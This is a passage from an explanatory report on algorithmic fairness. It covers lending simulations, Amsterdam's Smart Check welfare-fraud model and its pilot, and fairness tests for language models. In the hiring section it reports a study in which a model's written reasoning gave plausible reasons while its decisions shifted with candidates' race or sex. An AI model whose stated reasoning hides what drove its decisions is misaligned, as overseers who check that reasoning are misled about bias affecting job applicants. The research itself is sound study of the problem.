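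In their main theorem, fairness means lowering the refusal rate of the group the lender refuses more often, without refusing more people in the other group. The theorem applies if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person, on average, cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would. Any weight on fairness below some positive level is then a mistake, because a higher weight would be at least as good for both sides and better for one. This is because a loan at the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing today, and a borrower who repays comes back with a better score.

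Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same kind of credit data. A refusal subtracted 50 points and a default subtracted 150. When a repaid loan added 75 points, every weight below about 0.19 was a mistake in this sense. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When a repaid loan added 150 points, this threshold for the weight rose to about 0.27.

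The result depended on how the lender reduced unfairness. When fairness meant equal refusal rates, the lender also raised the cut-off for white applicants and lost good customers. With that definition, its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. This adds a financial argument for levelling up to the moral one that Mittelstadt and his co-authors make.

In this model, a policy is "fairer" if it refuses fewer people, whether or not their lives improve. In an extreme test, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score, while defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. Giving fairness more weight then led to more loans for Black applicants but made them less likely to be able to repay later. A lender that measured its success by accuracy appeared to improve, because its own loans had turned some of the people it later refused into bad risks. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence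 that a policy is helping anyone.

### Investing over many rounds

A fairness rule that costs a lender much of its profit over one year may cost it little over twenty years. Jabbari and Wang measure this with the price of fairness, the largest share of its possible profit that a lender could lose by obeying the rule. Their rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the lender has made its decisions.

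In a single round, the price can provably approach 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even when the groups' scores start out almost identical. A lender can't raise the lower group's scores much in one round, and each good loan to the higher group tends to widen the gap.

Jabbari and Wang prove that a simple investment policy can cost the lender only a small share of its profit over many rounds. The lender approves everyone whom a loan would help on average, including people on whom it expects to lose money at first. As these people repay, their scores rise and they become profitable. Suppose a lender would normally earn $100 a round, but investing reduces this to $60 for the first five rounds, after which it earns $100 again. Its total profit is 40% lower after five rounds but only 2% lower after a hundred.

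The proofs need strong assumptions. One version assumes that people who get loans rarely default, and that each repaid loan cuts their chance of defaulting by at least two thirds (from 30% to 10%, for example). Another version drops these assumptions but requires the lender to observe many loans to each person before updating their score. The policy never lends to people whom a loan would harm on average, so it can't close the part of the gap that is due to them.

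Part of the gap also closes because the higher-scoring group can't rise past the maximum score. Wealth has no maximum, so these results may not apply to it.

Jabbari and Wang also ran a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than a policy that sought immediate profit and two that restricted the gap in every round. It did so even though the simulated borrowers didn't meet one of the assumptions in the proof. The lender still has to survive its early losses, and a real lender might not recover them if the borrowers who improved moved to a competitor.

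### When people stop applying

A fairness rule about loan approvals can't help people who have stopped applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a lending simulator in which groups apply more often when they are wealthier and when the lender has recently approved their members. The simulator used US income data to generate 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men wealthier at the start. Software then learned a lending policy for each of several goals, taking into account how its decisions would affect later applications.

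| Lender's goal | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equal opportunity did hardly better than ignoring fairness. The wealth gaps under the two approaches differed by less than the variation between runs. The lender soon approved men and women who would repay at nearly equal rates, so the penalty stopped affecting it. But men applied about four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at around 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

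The wealth penalty almost closed the gap, and the lender kept about two thirds of its profit. The penalty worked much less well when the software didn't account for how people would respond. The gap was then 745, the lender earned less than a tenth as much, and women gained about five times as much wealth as men.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires a goal based on outcomes, but their results are mixed. When the goal was to raise the wealth of the poorer group, women gained about ten times as much as men and overtook them, leaving a final gap of 3,082. How a lender pursues better outcomes evidently matters too. The simulator also assumes that defaulting does not harm the borrower, so it leaves out the harm that worried Liu and colleagues. Including that harm could make generous lending look considerably worse.

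People's responses can also make fairness easier to achieve, as in Penn and Patty's model, where suitable incentives equalise the base rates.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

Because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, it can also misjudge how fair it is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that several fairness measures can show no disparity among accepted applicants even when the disparity across the whole population is large.

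A lender cannot measure violations of equal opportunity by looking only at the people it accepted. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points. But among the people it accepted, the lender approved 90 out of 90 in the first group and 40 out of 40 in the second, so the measured gap is zero. It would be zero whatever the lender did, because the data include only people who were approved.

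In a lending simulation, methods that relied on accepted applicants left a true gap of 30 to 41 points, about the same as under a method designed only for profit. The researchers' own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and approves some uncertain applicants to keep the predictions reliable, reduced the gap to three points. However, with this method, a lender that started with 1,000 units of money averaged 1,246 over the run, compared with 1,625 under the profit-only method.

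The method did less well in a simulation of admissions to an exam preparation course, where fairness meant equal pass rates in the two groups. None of the methods reached the target of a five-point gap. The gap was 12 points with the new method and 15 with the profit-seeking one. Even a method that had data on every outcome did not bring the gap below 12 points, so missing data was not the only obstacle.

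Approving uncertain applicants to learn about them can also hurt them. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, someone with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average. A lender that wants the information could take on more of this risk itself, for example by not reporting defaults on these trial loans.

### Choosing a goal for the long run

A fairness rule should be compared with what would happen without it. The risk that it will backfire is not enough reason to have no rule, because ordinary lending changes people's lives too. In the earlier example, a profit-seeking lender with no fairness rule raises group A's average score by 10.5 points and group B's by 42, so the gap grows by 31.5 points. Under parity, the gap grows by 42.75 points when group B is ten times as large as group A, but by only 6.75 when the groups are the same size.

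Even groups that start out equal can drift apart, so reaching equality once isn't enough. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models a society with limited opportunities in which one generation's success affects the next. Chance alone can put one group ahead, and selection on merit can then preserve its lead.

If equal treatment at each step doesn't determine what happens later, designers need a separate definition of long-term fairness. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, sorts the many definitions researchers have proposed. Choosing among them involves the same disagreements about values as before. Suppose two groups have average scores of 550 and 650. If both gain 50 points, they have benefited equally but are still 100 points apart. Someone who wants to close the gap must help the first group more.

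Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, first define fairness as equal gains between groups, and later add a version that accounts for the initial gap. They divide any difference in gains into the immediate effect of decisions, the delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and changes that would have happened even if the lender had refused everyone. In their lending simulations, training reduced the immediate part more than the delayed part.

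They also show when a short-term rule called benefit fairness supports the long-term goal. The rule gives people who would gain equally from a loan the same chance of getting one. This helps equalise the groups' gains if each group has a similar mix of people who would gain a lot and a little. Otherwise, the rule can conflict with the long-term goal. Suppose everyone in one group would gain 20 points from a loan, while in the other group half would gain 20 and half would gain 5. A lender that approves everyone who would gain 20 and no one else satisfies the rule, but the first group gains 20 points on average and the second gains 10.

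Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender chooses the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within a limit on lost profit. In the first table, the lender earns 10 units from its best applicants in group A. If it gives up five of those units, it can also approve the people with a 75% chance of repaying, which is the best result for the group. This approach avoids lending to people whom a loan would harm on average, but it relies on accurately predicting how loans affect borrowers. It also ignores group B, so it may leave a large gap between the groups.

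### How little comes from real lending

Very little of this evidence shows what happens after a real lender adopts a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues, and the researchers who built on their work, used real data for starting points such as credit scores, incomes and repayment rates, but they assumed many of the later effects, including the 75-point gain and 150-point loss.

Palit and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. A lender's records usually come from one approval rule, so they don't show how people would respond to another. Testing a rule that researchers expect to harm people would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. Real deployments sometimes produce surprises. For example, the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed between testing and the pilot. But a pilot doesn't show what happens to people years later. The closest long-term evidence may come from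 policies that don't involve algorithms. Lear and Zhang cite a 2007 study by Holzer that found affirmative action in hiring benefited minority and low-income communities.

Lenders could learn more without experimenting on anyone. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same scores, so comparing their credit records two years later would show how a loan affected people near the cut-off. Lenders would learn less about people far below it, who might also get loans under a strict parity rule.

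## What happened when Amsterdam built a welfare check around a chosen definition?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a fairness definition, corrected the model to meet it, and tried it on real applicants. It also let journalists examine the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. This required some trust, and the city couldn't reproduce all its earlier figures exactly, although the results were much the same.

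### Why the city wanted a model

Dutch authorities already had a bad record with software of this kind. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned in 2021. According to Amnesty International (2023), a discriminatory algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud was partly to blame. More than a hundred municipalities, including Amsterdam, also used the Fraud Scorecard for two decades. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes it as a spreadsheet and a script. Its risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender.

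By 2019, Amsterdam caseworkers read each welfare application and sent doubtful ones to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave reporters figures showing that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the city had "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

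Officials wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to investigators, with problems found in a larger share of those cases. Catching mistakes early would also protect applicants, who have to pay back any money they should not have received. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The city later estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

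### Learning from old investigations

The model worked like this:

1. The city's data scientists collected about 3,400 past investigations and labelled each application as "investigation-worthy" or not.
2. They trained an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each feature adds to a score.
3. The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
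4. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.
5. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that the model could inherit the caseworkers' past biases.

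The past investigations were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half of the training files had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

### Which group did the first model treat worse?

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
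| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

An honest non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one. But the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so an investigator who opened only the flagged files might have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

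The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficient the predictions were and missed the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The chosen measure also has a practical advantage, because the city can calculate it from the number of applicants and the results of its investigations. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know the truth about people it never investigated.

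Two groups can have the same false positive share even if honest applicants in one are more likely to be flagged, because the groups can contain different proportions of honest applicants. The model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of honest Dutch applicants, so about 53% of Dutch applicants must have been honest. The same calculation gives 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have met the city's definition, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

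This matters much less among ordinary applicants, because most of them are honest. For example, if the base rates are 5% and 8%, a false positive share of 5% in both groups gives false positive rates of 5.3% and 5.4%.

Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the city's measure the false positive rate, but the two are different. It says non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, which fits the false positive shares (17.7 divided by 13.7 is 1.29). The figure is 70% when calculated from the false positive rate.

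It's also unclear how these measures relate to the law. Amsterdam published its *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, and other Dutch guidance has followed. But *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure where quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the past

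In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts then ran the same test on their caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

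To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. A file's weight determines how much the learning procedure cares about getting that file right. These invented numbers show the principle:

| Past investigations | Files | Weight | Files × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
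| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before reweighting, 60% of the non-Western files and 40% of the Western ones are labelled investigation-worthy, so the model gains accuracy by using any feature that correlates with nationality. After reweighting, both figures are 50%, and such a feature no longer helps unless it predicts problems for some other reason. Reweighting doesn't change the labels, so any mistakes caseworkers made in the old files remain.

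Reweighting succeeded by the city's measure, since people with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took these results as permission to continue. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

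The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too. The city didn't notice this because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city also made no attempt to correct the bias against men.

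Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, and calls this mathematically guaranteed. That is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorems support. They show that certain measures usually can't all be equal at once, but they don't rule out improving several of them together.

The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants:

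| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 55.6% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Four of the five gaps between the groups shrink, one of them to zero, and the fifth stays the same. This would still have been a poor policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more of the applications that need checking. But it widens none of the gaps, so the widening that Lighthouse found after reweighting came from that particular correction.

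### The people who asked the city to stop

The Participation Council, an official advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed the project most strongly. In late 2021, the Smart Check team presented the project to the council, including the data, the bias analysis and the effects on caseworkers' jobs. After two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project in March 2022.

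Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises its reasons. Members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They objected to using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In their letter, they said about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

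A different fairness formula would have answered at most the first objection. The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and then carried on. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, said they had distrusted the project from the start and had asked whether the model would benefit them.

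Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, agreed with the council. He wrote to officials that reweighting by nationality could leave the model with a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubted that the city could legitimately use records of past behaviour to predict what people would do.

Other outsiders disagreed about whether governments should use AI in such decisions. Amnesty International opposes any such use and considers it virtually impossible to build a system free of bias. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises ministries, would accept profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions. Deloitte and the city's data protection officials had approved the project.

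The city's elected councillors were the last to be involved. Officials told them about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide. She wanted them to debate what kinds of profiling they considered justified, and even what they meant by bias. She thought no checklist could settle these questions.

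### The pilot

Accounts differ on when the pilot ran. The Pulitzer Center article gives March 2023 as the planned start, the Algorithm Register gives April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had built the model to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more than before, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. If half of all flags are wrong, for example, raising the number from 70 to 100 in every 1,000 applications means 15 more people are investigated unnecessarily.

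Openresearch.amsterdam reports the opposite about performance. It describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures. Lighthouse worked from the pilot's counts of right and wrong flags, so its account deserves more weight, but the comparison with caseworkers is weak in either case. According to Lighthouse, the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.)

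"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, a difference of about 18 people. The formula that researchers used on the pymetrics hiring data gives z = 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, z would be 2.1, and the same relative difference would count as statistically significant. The 22% figure therefore isn't enough to establish that the model was biased against women, but de Koning admitted that officials could not say definitely that it did not discriminate.

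### What went wrong

The rise in investigations has a likely explanation. The city trained the model on files in which problems were common, then applied it to ordinary applicants, among whom they were rare. This makes scores too high:

- In training, suppose half of the files are investigation-worthy, and 40% of those share some pattern, such as several recent addresses, compared with 20% of the other files. Two thirds of the files with the pattern are then investigation-worthy. The model gives them a score of 0.67, which is above the cut-off of 0.56.
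- In use, suppose only 50 of every 1,000 applicants are investigation-worthy. The pattern appears in 20 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950. The model still gives all 210 people a score of 0.67, although fewer than one in ten needs investigating.

Lighthouse found that the ratio of wrong flags to missed cases was much higher in the pilot than in earlier tests, and inferred that the cut-off for flagging was too low. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations.

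The earlier tests should have caught this. They may have missed it because they also relied on unusual cases. In the data behind the first model's figures, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. Those rates can't be typical of all applicants if caseworkers flagged about 7% of them.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, since the data scientists set the weights using one population and the city applied the model to another. But they never reweighted by sex, and the bias by sex reversed too. That reversal could have been a side effect of the reweighting, as the change for parents was. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022, or investigators may have interpreted "investigation-worthy" differently. The model's new bias also had the same direction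 as the caseworkers' old one, so the staff who judged whether flags were right may have influenced the result. Some of the change may have been chance. Raising the cut-off would not necessarily have fixed any of this.

### Going back to caseworkers

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained enormous bias. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve it. The councillors accepted the decision in April 2024.

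The city council had already abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The municipality's stated reason (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) was an evaluation that found the participation system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found the alderman's decision hard to accept. Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. De Zwart's warning about hidden layers of bias also applies to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, when no one had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

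Berkers and Chen are right that the old process was not a neutral fallback. Van der Vliet agreed with them on this point, since her council had always said that the old process discriminated. The city promised a report on bias among its staff and has postponed it several times. The welfare department may have other problems too. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council, the alderman's office reported that an external committee was looking into an anonymous message about racism in the department, and that the facts were not yet known.

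Even so, the city had good reason to stop this version of the model. It was sending more people to investigators without finding problems more often, so the burden of the experiment fell on applicants. The case against another year of work is less clear. The city could have raised the cut-off and gone back to testing the model without acting on its results, while caseworkers decided the same applications. That would have provided the direct comparison the pilot lacked, and it might have shown that a corrected model was fairer than the caseworkers.

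It would not have satisfied the Participation Council or de Zwart, who doubted that the city needed the model at all. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a tool could have the same unequal error rates as Smart Check, but a person it flagged by mistake would probably get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

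## Can a general-purpose AI model be given fairness as a goal?

Amsterdam's Smart Check did one job, and investigators could later find out whether its flags were right. A general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has no fixed job. The benefits office from the earlier example might use the same model to score claims, write letters to claimants and answer their questions about the rules, while somebody else uses it to plan a wedding.

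Most of the formal definitions of fairness need a decision, a population and a true outcome. All three exist when a model scores claims, but not when it writes a letter, because it selects nobody and no later investigation can show that the letter was a false positive. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know in advance who will use it or for what, so it is hard to decide which groups to compare.

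### Why nobody can guarantee it in general

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the standard approaches to fairness and argues that developers can't guarantee any of them for a general-purpose model.

Hiding people's race or sex from a model works badly even when the data is in a table and developers can delete a column. With a language model they can't do it at all, because ordinary writing is full of such information. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. If an editor removes the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer infer that she probably went to Brazil and found the trip easy because she speaks Portuguese. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts that don't mention them.

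The developers of a reoffending score can equalize its error rates for the people who come before one county's courts. A general-purpose model is trained on text from the internet, which isn't a sample of any such population. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no useful model can be fair for every population it might be used on. Individual fairness would need a measure of who is similar to whom for every possible task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for each one.

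A general-purpose model may also need information for one task that it should ignore in another. A lender shouldn't take an applicant's sex into account, but a doctor asking about a drug may need the model to consider whether the patient is pregnant. Removing everything that could be sensitive in some setting would leave the model with little useful information. A system can also be unfair even if each of its components is fair, so a developer who tests a chat model and an image generator separately still doesn't know how they will behave when one passes requests to the other.

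Some people with a stake in an AI system never use it. A search engine or a chatbot that recommends coffee shops can treat San Francisco's shops fairly by giving each a reasonable share of attention. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer from websites without sending them any visitors, so it could treat all of those websites equally and still give them nothing.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion, unlike the theorems about risk scores, was not derived mathematically. They also accept that someone may invent a definition of fairness that suits general-purpose models better, and that nobody has measured how far models can satisfy the existing definitions.

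The argument rules out only a guarantee of fairness across every use, which is less than the paper's title suggests. An employer who uses a language model to screen applicants for one job knows what decision is being made and about whom, and eventually gets some evidence about who did the job well. She can therefore calculate the same rates as for any other hiring tool, but she can't rely on the developer's assurance that the model is fair.

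They therefore want developers to share data on how people use the models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases, and they want tests tied to particular uses and harms. They suggest using AI to simulate users and grade answers, because there are far too many uses for people to test by hand. They also think a model may one day be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever setting it is used. But they warn that a model that enforced fairness too early could spread its own blind spots.

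### Measuring unfairness in generated text

Researchers who test language models often look for associations. They might ask a model to complete a sentence about an engineer and count how often it writes "he", change "she" to "he" in a request and compare the answers, or count the words in its output that appear on a list of insults. These measures are easy to produce, but it isn't always clear how they relate to fairness, which is a problem of construct validity. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari cite a case in which a measure of toxic language ignored dialect and cultural context, so it flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

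Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, think researchers go too quickly from a vague worry to a number. They ask anyone who designs a test to state three things first: the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that justify a difference (which they call morally decisive) and the factors that don't (morally arbitrary). The model is then fair if

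F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d),

where b is the benefit or harm, d is a level of the decisive factors, s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary ones, and F is the distribution of b. In words, people who are alike in what matters should have the same prospects, whatever else is true of them.

Suppose a teacher uses a model to write references. The benefit is how strongly a letter recommends the student, the decisive factor is the student's record, and the arbitrary factor is sex. A tester could invent 100 records, submit each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and have readers rate the letters with the names removed. If the letters for men tend to be stronger than those for women with the same records, the model fails.

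The older definitions are special cases. If b is a yes-or-no decision and d is the true outcome, the condition is error-rate balance, and if nothing counts as decisive, it is statistical parity. So the framework extends to generated text, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement. A teacher who thinks that hardship should count in a student's favour will include it among the decisive factors, and a colleague who disagrees will get a different result from the same letters. Truong and colleagues say that they don't settle such disputes, but their framework does require each side to write down its assumptions.

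### When treating everyone alike is the mistake

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was generating pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It also varied race and gender in pictures of other historical soldiers and politicians, nearly all of whom were men of European descent. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and said it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

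The aim was reasonable for many requests. A request for a picture of a doctor leaves race and gender open, and a model that always draws a white man gives a false impression of who doctors are. The mistake was to apply the aim to requests that already stated or implied race and gender.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see the episode as part of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that ignored group differences. A model could do well on those tests and still tell a user that the US military has the same fitness requirements for men and women, as Claude did. Wang and colleagues say such a model lacks difference awareness, the ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently.

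They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test it. In each set, 1,000 questions require distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 require treating them the same. Four sets test facts. One question asks which group a synagogue could limit its search for an executive director to, and the right answer is Reform Jews, because US law makes some exceptions for religious employers. The other four sets test values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

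They calculate two scores:

- DiffAware is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group.
- CtxtAware is the number of those right picks, divided by the right picks plus all the times the model picked a group when it should have treated both the same.

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that have one, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that picked a group on every question, and the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both.

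Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, had nearly perfect scores of 0.95 or higher on popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but not better DiffAware scores.

The researchers tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models reversed correct answers about facts. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would, after a reminder to be fair, answer that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

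The results on facts are the most convincing, since an answer about the law or the workforce is right or wrong. The value questions have a "correct" answer only for people who share certain values. One set asks whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and counts "yes" as correct. American conservatives in the experiments by Lima and colleagues would mostly have disagreed, and a model's "no" may simply reflect their values. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of the sets, and advise against averaging across sets.

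Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the value questions in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, testing ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Their remedy is to have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer. Compared with several other prompting methods, this gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

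That is some evidence that the models already had the ability, although a model can also raise its DiffAware score by drawing distinctions too freely. Other results from the same study are harder to explain by a simple shortcut. In some cases, the models applied the equal-treatment rule at the first step instead of the second. In others, the researchers corrected the model's first-step answer, but its final answer did not improve or got worse.

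### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, so researchers can test the models on a definite decision. They usually do this by submitting the same résumé under different names. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, brought the gap between groups close to zero.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated those tests and got the same result. They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in place. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the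 gap grew from 2 points to 11.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Other studies of language models have found a preference for white-associated names, so an auditor can't assume which group a model will favour. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but removing those phrases left the gaps about as large.

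It was also hard to predict when a gap would appear. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason before answering, then came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't help to detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, and a recruiter who checked it would have found a plausible reason for every rejection.

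Since instructions were unreliable, the researchers edited the models' internal activity instead:

1. They ran the model on text about Black and white people, and recorded the average activity (a long list of numbers) for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. They found one for sex in the same way.
3. Whenever the model reads a résumé, they measure how far its activity lies along each direction and move it to the midpoint between the groups.

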